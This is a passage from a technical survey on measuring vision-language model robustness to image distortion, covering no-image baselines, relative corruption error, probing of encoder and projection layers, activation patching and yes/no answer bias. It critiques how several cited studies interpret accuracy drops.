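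Other models' failures are a better guide than distortion strength to which combinations to try first. With 25 joint tests per question, starting with the strongest combinations found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, while starting with those that had most often made the other three models fail found about 80%. Blur with keyboard errors had the highest failure rate of any pairing for both Qwen models. When the models had passed both tests separately, the combination made Qwen2.5-VL fail 4.0% of the time and Qwen3-VL 2.4%.

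## What a drop says about reliance on the image

Researchers often take a small drop under distortion as a sign that a model hardly uses the picture. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model that uses the image loses accuracy when a distortion damages it.
2. This model loses little accuracy.
3. Therefore, this model uses the image little.

*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) replaced every photograph with a black picture. Accuracy fell so little that the paper concludes the model "only makes limited use of the visual information".

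Distorting an image often fails to lower the accuracy of a model that uses it, so a small drop does not show that the model ignores the image. The encoder may produce nearly the same features from the distorted image, the question may need only coarse detail that survives the distortion, or the answer may be easy to guess from the text. A large drop is also imperfect evidence of heavy reliance on the image, because an unfamiliar input may disrupt a model that could have guessed the answer from the question alone.

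In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted visual tokens before they reached the language model on POPE, a test that asks whether a named object is in the picture. With 75% of the tokens gone, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B lost only about 3% of their accuracy. Lan and colleagues point out that redundant features, coarse questions and language priors could each explain the small drop. They add that the encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens may still describe the deleted parts.

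### What no-image accuracy can separate

No-image accuracy is a model's accuracy when the tester removes the image or replaces it with one that carries no information. Comparing it with the clean and distorted scores rules out some explanations, as these invented results show:

| Clean | Distorted | No image | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 74% | Most answers are guessable |
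| 80% | 76% | 35% | The image matters, and the distortion spares what the model needs |
| 80% | 40% | 35% | The distortion destroys most of the useful information |
| 80% | 30% | 45% | The damaged image misleads or upsets the model |

The first row still does not show that the model ignores the image. A model may read the colour of a banana from a photograph even if it could also answer "yellow" without one. No-image accuracy shows how often the model can answer correctly from the text alone, but not how it reached its answer when it also had the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) likewise argues that the output alone cannot reveal whether an answer that seems to come from the picture actually did.

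The result in the second row could reflect either a robust encoder or a coarse question. Lan and colleagues' other tests help to separate these explanations. They took POPE questions about objects in the picture and blacked out only the object. Models that needed to see the object should then have stopped answering "yes". With a black mask in the object's exact shape, the seven models still answered "yes" 67% to 94% of the time, compared with 93% to 99% for the original pictures. With a black rectangle over the object, the range was 44% to 84%.

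Even a robust encoder cannot recover an object whose pixels are gone, so the models must have used other information, such as the rest of the scene. A kitchen, for example, makes a spoon likely. The exact-shape mask is a weaker test than the rectangle because a black patch shaped like a chair still suggests a chair. Lan and colleagues also replaced the object with an unrelated one, and six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases.

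### The white-image test

Chen and colleagues ran an early no-image test by replacing the images with a blank white picture. The adapted models kept more than half of their clean-image scores on VQAv2, GQA and NLVR2. Captioning scores fell most, since a captioning model gets no question as a clue. Ordinary distortions showed the same pattern. At severity 5, the fully fine-tuned CLIP-BART kept 84.9% of its VQAv2 score on average but only 68.4% of its captioning score.

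Keeping "more than half" of the clean-image score means something different on each dataset. On NLVR2, the fully fine-tuned model scored 73.01% on clean images, so random guessing, at about 50%, would preserve 68% of its score, and keeping only half would require doing worse than chance. On VQAv2, the same model scored 66.75%, and the question-only model that Goyal and colleagues tested would reach about two thirds of that. The white-image result is therefore roughly what we would expect from the language prior.

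The test removes only the image, so it does not establish Chen and colleagues' view that language matters more than vision in these tasks. Removing the question would also eliminate most of the score. Each input can be necessary for many questions, so the two losses need not add up to 100%.

### Visual gain and relative corruption error

*VLM-RobustBench* uses no-image accuracy to correct the measured drop:

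visual gain = clean accuracy − no-image accuracy

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − distorted accuracy) / visual gain

Visual gain is the number of points the image adds. Relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of that gain that a distortion removes. At an RCE of 0%, the distorted image is as useful as the clean one. At 100%, it is no more useful than no image, and above 100% the model would do better without it.

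Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on clean MMBench images and had a visual gain of 48.2 points, so its no-image accuracy was 42.0%. The most harmful setting, strong upsampling, cost it 30.2 points:

relative drop = 30.2 / 90.2 = 33%

relative corruption error = 30.2 / 48.2 = 63%

The model's score fell by a third, but the image's contribution to that score fell by nearly two thirds. The remaining 60.0% looks respectable mainly because the model scored 42.0% without any picture.

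The two measures are linked by the share of the clean score that a model keeps without the image:

relative corruption error = relative drop / (1 − no-image accuracy / clean accuracy)

Qwen3-VL-8B keeps 47% of its score without the image, so its RCE is always about 1.9 times its relative drop. For a model that keeps 75%, the multiplier is 4. Because the multiplier differs between models, the correction can change their order. These are results for two sizes of Molmo2 under the same strong upsampling:

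| | Molmo2-4B | Molmo2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| No-image accuracy | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| Drop | 33.1 points | 33.9 points |
| Relative drop | 37% | 38% |
| Relative corruption error | 76% | 70% |

The smaller model has the smaller relative drop but the larger RCE because it is better at guessing from the text alone. This is also a drawback of RCE, because when a distortion affects two models equally, the one that can answer more questions from the text alone gets the worse score.

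The correction also changes how surprising some results look. Lan and colleagues found that covering or corrupting most of a picture lowered accuracy "disproportionately little". The table gives POPE accuracy with black covering 75% of the picture's area, and for a mixture of 25% original picture and 75% noise. They label their baseline "no image", but describe it in their appendix as an entirely black picture.

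| Model | Clean | All black | 75% black | RCE | 75% noise | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 50% | 81% | 33% | 60% | 78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 50% | 76% | 41% | 72% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 57% | 80% | 38% | 54% | 108% |

Qwen3-VL-32B's score fell from 96% to 81%, a relative drop of 16%. But guessing gives 50% on this test, so the model lost about a third of the 46 points it had gained over guessing by using the picture. Chen and colleagues' results need the same correction. The fully fine-tuned model kept more than half of its VQAv2 score with a white picture, so the real picture added less than 33.4 points. Distortions at severity 5 removed about 15% of its score on average, which was more than a quarter of what the picture added.

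### When the image adds little

Dividing by visual gain works badly when the gain is small. On MMMU-Pro, the average gain was 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Gemma-3-12B shows what this does to the ratio. Its average drop, calculated from the published ratios, was about the same on both tests, but its mean RCE was almost four times as high on MMMU-Pro:

| Gemma-3-12B | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
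|---|---|---|
| Visual gain | 44.1 points | 10.8 points |
| Average drop | 2.8 points | 2.6 points |
| Mean relative corruption error | 6.4% | 24.2% |

Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 7.1 points from seeing the images on MMMU-Pro. The two worst distortion settings lowered its score by 7.4 points, giving an RCE of 104%, and *VLM-RobustBench* calls these distortions "truly adversarial". But the 0.3-point difference amounts to one or two questions, so it is not evidence that a distorted image was worse than no image.

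The same model's mean RCE was −6.8%, because its average score rose slightly under distortion, by a margin that chance could explain.

The gain is also uncertain. If removing the image changes a quarter of a model's answers from right to wrong or the reverse, the standard error of the gain on a test of this size is at least two points. A measured gain of 7.1 points would then be compatible with a true gain of about 3 to 11 points, so a drop of two points could mean an RCE anywhere from 18% to 67%. *VLM-RobustBench* considers the division well defined because every gain exceeded 7 points, but that only prevents division by zero and does not make the ratio precise.

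*VLM-RobustBench* attributes the small gains from the image on MMMU-Pro to a greater reliance on language priors. The scores suggest instead that models had little accuracy to lose mainly because they could not answer most MMMU-Pro questions even with the image. Averaged over the nine models, accuracy with clean images was 36% on MMMU-Pro and 88% on MMBench. Without images, the averages were much closer, at about 24% and 41.5%.

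A model can gain little from adding the image because it uses the image poorly or because it ignores it. For example, it might examine a circuit diagram, misread it and do no better than guessing. On the same MMMU-Pro questions, Qwen3-VL-30B gained 17.0 points from the images and Qwen3-VL-4B gained 7.1, although their no-image scores were within a point of each other. This difference does not show that the smaller model used the images less.

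### Removed, blank, noisy and mismatched images

The no-image score depends on what the tester puts in place of the picture. *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans* (2025) compares three replacements on one task about possessive words:

| Model | No image | Empty image | Unrelated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 63.3% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 3 | 65.7% | 63.3% | 39.1% |
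| Llama 4 Scout | 39.1% | 42.2% | 48.4% |
| Ovis2-4B | 2.3% | 7.0% | 31.2% |
| Ovis2-8B | 48.4% | 0% | 0% |

No single replacement gives the lowest score for every model, and the choice affects the RCE. If GPT-4o scored 90% with the right images and 80% with distorted ones, its RCE would be 51% when calculated from its score with no image, 37% with an empty image and 16% with an unrelated one.

Removing the image is the most direct test of how well a model can answer from the text alone, but some models cannot run without an image. *HumanVQA* (2026) therefore uses only the text for models that accept it and adds a uniform grey image for the others. A model may also refuse to answer when the image is missing, which counts as a wrong answer even if it could have guessed correctly. Scores as low as Ovis2-8B's 0% could come from refusals or from answers in an unusable form.

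A white or black picture keeps the input format the same, but it is not neutral for every question. The correct answer to "Is there a dog?" about a white picture is "no". A model that gives this answer is using the image, but the tester marks it wrong if the original photograph contained a dog.

Random noise doesn't suggest an empty scene, but it looks unlike anything in ordinary photographs. When Lan and colleagues added an "unknown" option to POPE, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the pictures that were 75% noise and Gemma-3-12B chose it for 78%, but neither ever chose it for the entirely black picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it for either kind of picture.

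A mismatched image is a real photograph, so it is familiar to the encoder. Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, swapped images at random among the test questions, five times for each question, and defined:

perceptual score = clean accuracy − average accuracy with swapped images

Swapping images is preferred because, unlike adding noise or using a blank colour, it has no settings to choose. Dividing the drop in accuracy after a swap by clean accuracy gives a relative drop, which allows comparison between models on the same task. By this measure, newer and more accurate VQA models relied on the image less than their predecessors did.

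However, the swapped picture contains its own information, which is usually wrong for the question. If the question is "What colour is the banana?" and the photograph shows a white bathroom, a model that ignores the picture will answer "yellow", while one that uses it may answer "white". The second model gets a lower baseline because it responds to the image. A swap therefore measures how strongly a model follows whatever picture it receives, while removing the image measures how well it can guess without one. GPT-4o's 44-point gap between no image and an unrelated image suggests that it often followed the wrong picture. A tester interested in both should report the two baselines separately.

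*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (2025) combines several baselines. The model answers each question four times, with a black image, a white image, noise and no image, and the most common answer counts as its text-only answer. This reduces the influence of any single baseline but hides the disagreement between them.

### How much models can guess

Strong models can answer many questions on some current benchmarks without seeing the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two generations of Gemini Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical and two based on video. Without any visual input, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average, and between 60% and 99% on individual benchmarks. If a model keeps 75% of its accuracy without images, seeing them adds only the other 25%, so a distortion that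 lowers its normal score by 10% removes 40% of that gain.

Changing the prompt can also change the visual gain, even when the model and questions stay the same. Asadi and colleagues asked the questions as if an image were present, and the models often described one that did not exist. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell markedly. Mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy.

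A model's no-image score can also understate how much can be answered from the text alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the average radiologist and all the frontier models they compared. The dataset's wording must contain patterns that a general model has not learned but a fine-tuned one could exploit.

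Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, found a more extreme case. They replaced every picture with noise and asked eight models multiple-choice questions that could be answered by common sense. The models averaged more than 95%, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. On such questions the image can add at most five points to the average, so the models would look almost perfectly robust even if the picture were completely destroyed.

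Accuracy with noise was much lower on questions about pictures that Lin and colleagues designed to defy expectations, such as a black banana or a burning ice cube. The two sets used different types of question, so the gap is not due only to the pictures. Still, such pictures suit a distortion test. If a model answers "black" when the picture of the black banana is clear and "yellow" when it is blurred, the change shows when the model falls back on the language prior.

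Models can also score near zero without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 540 images from 21 benchmarks. On the original benchmark questions, six open models answered 40% to 69% correctly with the image but only 5% to 9% without it. Their no-image accuracy was also below 10% on harder questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the same images.

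Singla and colleagues conclude that textual priors cannot answer these questions. But the scores for the original questions are surprisingly low, since their sources include GQA and ScienceQA, where a model should be able to guess some answers. Refusals may account for part of the fall, and counting them would show how much. If the low scores reflect guessing ability, scores on these questions need little correction for guessing. For example, a model that falls from 50% to 40%, with a no-image score of 7%, has a relative drop of 20% and an RCE of 23%.

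### When a missing image does extra harm

Visual gain counts the whole drop in performance from removing an image as lost visual information. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, give a reason to doubt this. They tested five early pre-trained transformers, including ViLBERT, UNITER and LXMERT, using input ablation, which removes part of the input without retraining the model.

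Frank and colleagues gave models a photograph and its caption, with the words for one object hidden, and had them predict those words. They replaced the feature vectors of the image regions with the average vector over the test data, to keep the input close to what the models had been trained on. Replacing the whole image raised prediction error by up to 25%. Replacing only the regions that showed the object raised it much less, which again suggests that models use the wider scene.

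BERT, a text-only model, was also trained on the same captions as the five image-text models. The image-text models predicted the hidden words better than BERT when they had the image but worse when they didn't, so they made poorer use of the text alone.

This comparison splits visual gain into two parts:

visual gain = (clean accuracy − text-only model's accuracy) + (text-only model's accuracy − no-image accuracy)

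Suppose a VQA model scores 75% with images and 40% without them, while a text-only model trained on the same questions scores 50%. The visual gain is 35 points. The image supplies 25 points that the text-only model could not get, and the other 10 may reflect the disruption of losing an expected input. If a distortion lowers accuracy by 15 points, its RCE is 43% with 40% as the guessing level and 60% with 50% as the guessing level.

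The split is not exact. BERT trained only on text, so it may simply have become better at predicting words. An average vector repeated for every region is also unusual input, even if each of its values is typical. But the result shows that a large drop does not prove that a model got all of those answers from the image.

### Training that makes the drop larger

If a small drop can mean that a model is guessing, a model that uses the image better might show a larger drop. Liu, Leng and colleagues (2026) adopt this view in *See First, Answer Later*, where they test Visual Evidence Pre-Alignment (VEPA), a training method applied between general pre-training and fine-tuning.

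During VEPA, the model sees an image and a question but does not answer. It writes a description of the relevant visual details. A separate language model, which cannot see the image, tries to answer the question from the description. The reward is:

reward = solved × honest × repetition factor

"Solved" is 1 if the language model gets the right answer and 0 otherwise. "Honest" is 0 if the description simply gives the answer away. The last factor, which is at most 1, reduces the reward for repetitive text. For each question, the model writes several descriptions, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

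Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with and without VEPA, then fine-tuned both versions on the same questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset that requires general knowledge. They tested both on ChartQA, which asks about charts, and on GQA. They report the share of clean accuracy that each version kept under distortion, and treat a lower share as a sign of greater reliance on the image. Multiplying the shares by the clean scores gives the actual accuracies:

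| | ChartQA, no VEPA | ChartQA, VEPA | GQA, no VEPA | GQA, VEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.9% | 59.0% | 52.1% | 53.1% |
| Partial noise | 39.1% | 40.1% | 45.6% | 46.0% |
| Blur | 4.4% | 4.4% | 43.7% | 44.4% |
| Pure noise | 3.2% | 3.1% | 27.4% | 28.0% |
| Share kept under partial noise | 75.3% | 68.0% | 87.4% | 86.7% |

On ChartQA, VEPA raised accuracy by 7 points on clean charts but by only 1 point on partially noisy ones, so the share of accuracy kept under partial noise fell from 75.3% to 68.0%. Visual gain, measured against a pure-noise baseline, rose from 48.7 to 55.9 points. RCE under partial noise also rose, from 26% to 34%, so the extra accuracy depended on details that the noise destroyed.

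This larger drop is harmless, because the VEPA version is at least as accurate in every ChartQA condition except pure noise, where the difference is negligible. It would be a bad sign if clean accuracy had stayed the same and accuracy on noisy charts had fallen. The share of accuracy kept falls in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. A developer could also lower it by training a model to answer at random whenever a picture looked noisy.

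The type of distortion also matters. Pure noise in place of a chart leaves no visual evidence, so a model should score no better than it could by guessing. Partial noise leaves some of the chart readable, so higher accuracy is better there, regardless of the ratio. Liu and colleagues combine blur, partial noise and pure noise in one summary where lower is better, so robustness to partial noise counts against a model.

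The results also give little support to their claim that VEPA reduces reliance on language priors. On ChartQA, the model without VEPA scored only 3.2% with pure noise, so guessing was already adding little to its score. On GQA, where guessing does help, the pure-noise score was slightly higher after VEPA. The gain on charts may come partly from exposure to ChartQA questions, which were in the VEPA training data but not in the A-OKVQA fine-tuning data. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both versions on ChartQA, VEPA's advantage on clean charts shrank from 7.1 points to 0.8.

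The descriptions themselves are better evidence for VEPA. The text-only reader correctly answered 44.3% of questions from MMStar, a general visual test, when it used the VEPA version's descriptions, and 42.5% when it used the original model's. On POPE, its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 79.3%. The improvements are small, but longer descriptions don't explain them, because the VEPA version's descriptions were shorter.

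### Why retrieval needs almost no correction

In retrieval, a model without visual information can earn an RSUM of at most about 3.2 on Flickr30K. Subtracting this from the clean score barely changes the results that Qiu and colleagues reported:

| Model | Clean RSUM | Distorted RSUM | Relative drop | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
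| TCL, zero-shot | 563.8 | 427.4 | 24.2% | 24.3% |

The correction is even smaller on COCO because its gallery is larger. It would matter in a test that offered only two captions per image, where guessing is right 50% of the time, or in one where the query combined a photograph with helpful text.

CLIP's small drop therefore cannot be the result of guessing. The encoder could be robust, or the gallery could be easy enough that coarse detail picks out the right caption. A model can find the only photograph of a giraffe in a gallery through heavy blur, but if 50 photographs show giraffes, it needs to see how many are in each one and what they are doing. A small retrieval drop means that the distorted images kept enough information to separate them from the other candidates, and how much information that takes depends on the gallery.

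## Where the visual information is lost inside the model

When a model answers wrongly about a distorted image, the encoder may have failed to capture the relevant detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. The answer does not show which happened, so researchers examine the vectors at the encoder's output, the output of the projection (a small network that converts visual features into the language model's format), and the language model's output.

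### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the image, such as the object it shows, from the vectors at one point in a frozen model. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, trained linear probes at all three points on the average of each image's vectors. To check that the probes' accuracy came from information in the vectors, they also trained probes on randomly shuffled labels. For LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on everyday objects was at least 94% with the correct labels but only 10% to 16% with the shuffled ones.

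A successful probe proves that a simple classifier can read the information from the model's representations, but the model may not use it.

A probe can fail even when the encoder's output contains the information. On questions about whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another, the encoder probe for LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.2%, but the model's written answers scored 63.0%. The language model alone, without images, scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing. The model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the probe must have missed some of it. Averaging the patches probably removed much of the information about position.

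Chandhok and colleagues nevertheless attribute the loss of spatial information to the encoder. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern in charts, where probes recovered object positions with 100% accuracy from the encoders of three models but less accurately from the language-model layers. *Grid2Matrix* (2026) studies the encoders of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL with a small convolutional probe, which can use the locations of features.

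Distortion adds another difficulty because it can shift information without destroying it. Suppose that clean images of cats score +1 on some scale and clean images of dogs score −1, so a probe trained on them separates the two at 0. If blur adds 3 to every score, cats move to 4 and dogs to 2. The original probe would classify every dog as a cat, but one retrained on blurred images could separate them at 3 without error.

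### How an answer can look robust

Chandhok and colleagues applied four kinds of noise, two kinds of blur, and snow to photographs from Pascal VOC, an object-recognition dataset. These are the accuracies before and after distortion, averaged over the seven types:

| Model | Encoder probe | Projection probe | Response probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0% → 95.2% | 99.0% → 95.4% | 57.6% → 57.5% | 38.0% → 38.2% |
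| InstructBLIP | 98.0% → 95.3% | 98.6% → 95.9% | 95.0% → 90.5% | 70.0% → 69.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8% → 90.8% | 95.8% → 89.3% | 91.0% → 87.7% | 90.2% → 87.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 97.3% → 89.7% | 96.6% → 88.2% | 94.1% → 87.3% | 94.1% → 87.3% |

They conclude that the model's written answers only appear robust, because visual information, and therefore any damage to it, reaches them poorly. The object can be identified from BLIP-2's encoder features in 98% of clean photographs, but the model's written answers are right for only 38%. Distortion can't lower accuracy on the other 62%, because those answers are already wrong.

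A rough calculation shows how much this can explain. Assume that the written answer inherits the encoder's loss in proportion to its accuracy above the guessing level of 6.6%. For BLIP-2:

expected fall = 2.8 × (38.0 − 6.6) / (98.0 − 6.6) ≈ 1.0 point

| Model | Fall in encoder probe | Expected fall in answers | Actual fall in answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 2.8 points | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
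| LLaVA-1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 7.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The explanation fits BLIP-2 best. It accounts for little of LLaVA-1.5's apparent robustness, because that model already answered 90.2% of the clean questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5's language model receives every patch vector, while the probe receives only an average, so the language model may be less affected by distorted features. LLaVA-NeXT's answers hardly look robust, because their accuracy fell almost as much as that of its encoder probe.

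Distorted images cause InstructBLIP to lose visual information deeper in the model, even though its written answers stay stable. The accuracy of the probe on its response vectors fell by 4.5 points, more than the encoder probe's, while the accuracy of its written answers fell by only 0.5 points. On clean images, the same probe identified the right object 95% of the time but the model named it only 70% of the time, so part of the problem is putting the answer into words.

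The average accuracy of BLIP-2's response probe stays steady because large rises and falls offset each other. Accuracy rose from 57.6% to about 65% under snow and defocus blur, and fell to 54–55% under the other five distortions. Blur is unlikely to make objects that much easier to recognise, so these figures may be too unstable to show whether the response is robust.

Most of the difference between the BLIP and LLaVA families was already present in the encoder probes, though Chandhok and colleagues also suggest that the BLIP models' projection, a small transformer called a Q-Former, resists distortion better than LLaVA's simpler network. The additional loss at the projection was 0.8 points for both BLIP-2 and LLaVA-NeXT, 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5 and zero for InstructBLIP.

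A probe for broad object categories may also miss damage to finer details. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the projection and found that 40% to 60% of them changed. High information loss in image patches also predicted where models struggled with visual questions. The projection can therefore preserve the information that an image shows a dog while disturbing the details that distinguish it from other dogs.

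The gap between encoder and answer accuracy is much larger for dog breeds. A probe of LLaVA-1.5's encoder identified the breed 91.9% of the time, but the model's written answers were right only 19.9% of the time. Chandhok and colleagues did not distort these photographs. Distortion could have lowered answer accuracy by only about 13 points before it reached the guessing level, even if the encoder had lost all information about the breed.

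### What distortion does to CLIP's features

LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and several studies have examined how distortion changes CLIP's vectors. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) measured the spread of these vectors on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, under 15 distortions at five levels of severity. As severity rose, the vectors for images of the same class moved closer together, and so did the average vectors of different classes. This resembles the crowding of queries in retrieval.

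Across the 75 distorted settings and the clean one, accuracy had a correlation of 0.98 with the spread between classes and 0.86 with the spread within classes.

Their explanation is that the encoder records the distortion as well as the object. In a simplified model with two classes, the variance between classes is:

between-class variance = C / (C + B + s²(D + N))

C is the strength of the features that identify the class, and B is the strength of irrelevant features such as background. D is a pattern that the distortion adds to every image, N is random noise, and s is the severity. If C = 20, B = 60, D = 15 and N = 5, the variance is 20/80, or 0.25, on clean images and falls to 20/160, or 0.125, at s = 2. It falls even though the class features are as strong as before, because CLIP scales every vector to the same length and the distortion takes up part of that fixed total.

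The model assumes that the class features survive, so it cannot show that they do. C may also shrink under strong blur. Bao and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They adjusted the encoder's normalisation layers to increase the spread between predicted classes, and this consistently improved accuracy, so some useful information must have remained. *Uniformity First* (2025) found that simple changes to the text prompt did not recover CLIP's losses on ImageNet-C.

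*Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) attributes more of the damage to steps after the encoder. The researchers studied classifiers that turn CLIP's vector into scores for human-readable concepts, then predict the class from those scores. At severity 5 on ImageNet, the vectors of distorted images had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 to those of the clean images, but the highest-scoring concept changed in 82% to 91% of images. They conclude that the encoder largely preserves the vector's direction, while the ranking of the concepts changes.

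A cosine similarity of 0.72 is an angle of about 44 degrees, which could easily matter to a classifier. The paper's comparison with a linear probe, which has no concept layer, gives a better idea of where accuracy is lost. These are the results at severity 3, averaged over ten distortions. CUB is a dataset of 200 bird species, and DCBM, LF-CBM and PCBM are the three concept models.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Fall | CUB | Fall |
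|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% → 56.7% | 23.0 points | 81.4% → 59.1% | 22.3 points |
| DCBM | 69.8% → 45.1% | 24.7 | 75.8% → 35.1% | 40.7 |
| LF-CBM | 75.5% → 53.2% | 22.3 | 75.1% → 39.7% | 35.4 |
| PCBM | 72.0% → 49.7% | 22.3 | 77.7% → 50.8% | 26.9 |

On ImageNet, the linear probe lost about as much as the concept models, so the drop can be explained without the concept layer. On CUB, the concept layer probably added to the loss, by up to 18 points. Zhang and colleagues describe their measurements as correlational and do not estimate how much of the loss comes from each stage. Training the linear probe on distorted vectors as well would show how much of its 23-point loss is recoverable.

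### Restoring clean states

A more direct way to test what a model uses is to run it on a clean image and a damaged one, copy some internal vectors from the clean run into the damaged run, and check whether this restores the right answer. *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this method to find which clean image vectors are enough to correct a wrong answer.

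*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced the image with random noise and restored only the vectors at the text positions. Qwen3-VL-4B then correctly answered 81.9% of recognition questions and about 95% of questions about relations and locations. This suggests that the text positions hold most of the visual information the model needs by the time it answers. The experiment restored these vectors at every layer, including late ones that may already contain the answer, so it does not show at which layers the visual information reached the text positions.

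This transfer makes a late loss of information at the image positions hard to interpret. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) found that information useful for segmentation, or outlining objects, builds up over the first two thirds of the language model and then drops steeply. That drop may do no harm if the information needed for the answer has already reached the text positions.

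Some models have no separate encoder, so the damage cannot be divided between an encoder and a language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that concepts in these models become readable gradually across the layers. In Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, a probe identified 94.2% of concepts before the first language-model layer.

### Failing to see and failing to know

To say where a pictured moth is native to, a model must recognise the species and know its range. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) separated failures of recognition from failures of knowledge in four models, using questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They first removed questions that any of the models could answer from a white picture.

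The model was asked whether each photograph showed the correct entity and whether it showed each of three wrong ones. To pass, the model had to answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the other three. Always saying "yes" fails, and random answers pass one time in 16.

If the model passed, they degraded the photograph step by step with blur, noise, JPEG compression and shrinking, and asked again after each step. They kept the first version that the model no longer recognised. The model had recognised the clean photograph, so ignorance of the entity could not explain the failure. The full set of tests gives five outcomes:

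| What the model does | Label |
|---|---|
| Does not recognise the original photograph | Unknown entity |
| Recognises the original but not a degraded copy | Visual-evidence failure |
| Recognises the entity but answers correctly only when the question names it | Unrecallable fact |
| Recognises the entity but answers wrongly even when the question names it | Unknown fact |
| Recognises the entity and answers correctly | Success |

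On the original photographs, the models did not know the relevant fact for 51% to 64% of the plant and animal questions and about 37% of the others. They did not know the entity for 6% to 26% of the plant and animal questions and 9% to 23% of the others. No model answered more than 35% of either set correctly. This limits what a distortion test on such questions can show. If a model does not know a moth's range, making the moth unrecognizable does not lower its accuracy.

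Vo and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish visual-evidence failures from unknown entities before the model answered. A probe on the vector at the last image position scored 97.0 out of 100 for how well it ranked the two groups, compared with 31.4 for a random ranking. Measures of the model's uncertainty about its answer did little better than random.

The probe may have scored highly by detecting blur or noise rather than visual-evidence failures, since all of those failures involved degraded photographs and all the unknown entities were shown in originals. This is plausible because *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) found that vision encoders record how a photograph was taken and processed. A fairer test would also degrade the photographs of unknown entities.

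Such controlled checks are still more informative than sorting errors by their wording. Erol used GPT-4o to label wrong answers as object blindness, semantic drift (the right object with a wrong detail) or prior bias. Erol gave GPT-4o the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, but not the image, so the labels could not distinguish a misread colour from a guess.

### When noise turns "yes" into "no"

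Another weakness of the recognition check is that a shift in answer bias can look like a loss of visual information. If degradation makes a model more inclined to say "no", the model will reject the correct entity while continuing to reject the wrong ones, even if it has lost less visual information than those answers suggest.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) found such a shift in three models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, which Vo and colleagues also tested. They added Gaussian noise, glass blur or motion blur at increasing strength to 2,400 computer-generated scenes from CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, and asked questions such as "Is there a gray sphere in the image?" Accuracy fell towards zero on questions where the right answer was always "yes".

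A model that had lost all the visual information and guessed "yes" and "no" equally often would score 50%. Any accuracy below that reflects a preference for "no", so the score doesn't directly measure how much information was lost.

In an invented example, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.84 when the object is present and 0.10 when it is absent. Noise then multiplies both probabilities by 0.3, to about 0.25 and 0.03. Both are now below the threshold of 0.5, so the model always answers "no". Its accuracy falls from 100% to 0% on a test where every correct answer is "yes", and from 100% to 50% on a balanced one. The probability of "yes" is still higher when the object is present, so lowering the threshold to 0.1 would make every answer correct again.

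Fedzechkina and colleagues also measured the average probability of "yes" on about 1,000 pairs of COCO photographs and objects they contained. These are a LLaVA model's results at the second-strongest level of each distortion:

| Distortion | Whole picture | Object only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Glass blur | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Motion blur | 0.38 | 0.43 |

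Under Gaussian noise, the probability stayed much higher when the surroundings were clear, which is another sign that models use the wider scene. Under glass blur, clear surroundings gave no such benefit at this level.

Some evidence suggests that the models retained more visual information than their answers showed. A probe on Qwen3-VL's internal vectors identified the target's size with 89% accuracy and its material with 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. These results pool clean and distorted scenes, so they do not show how much information survived the strongest noise. The probe also identified shape perfectly, but the question always named the shape, so that information could have come from the text.

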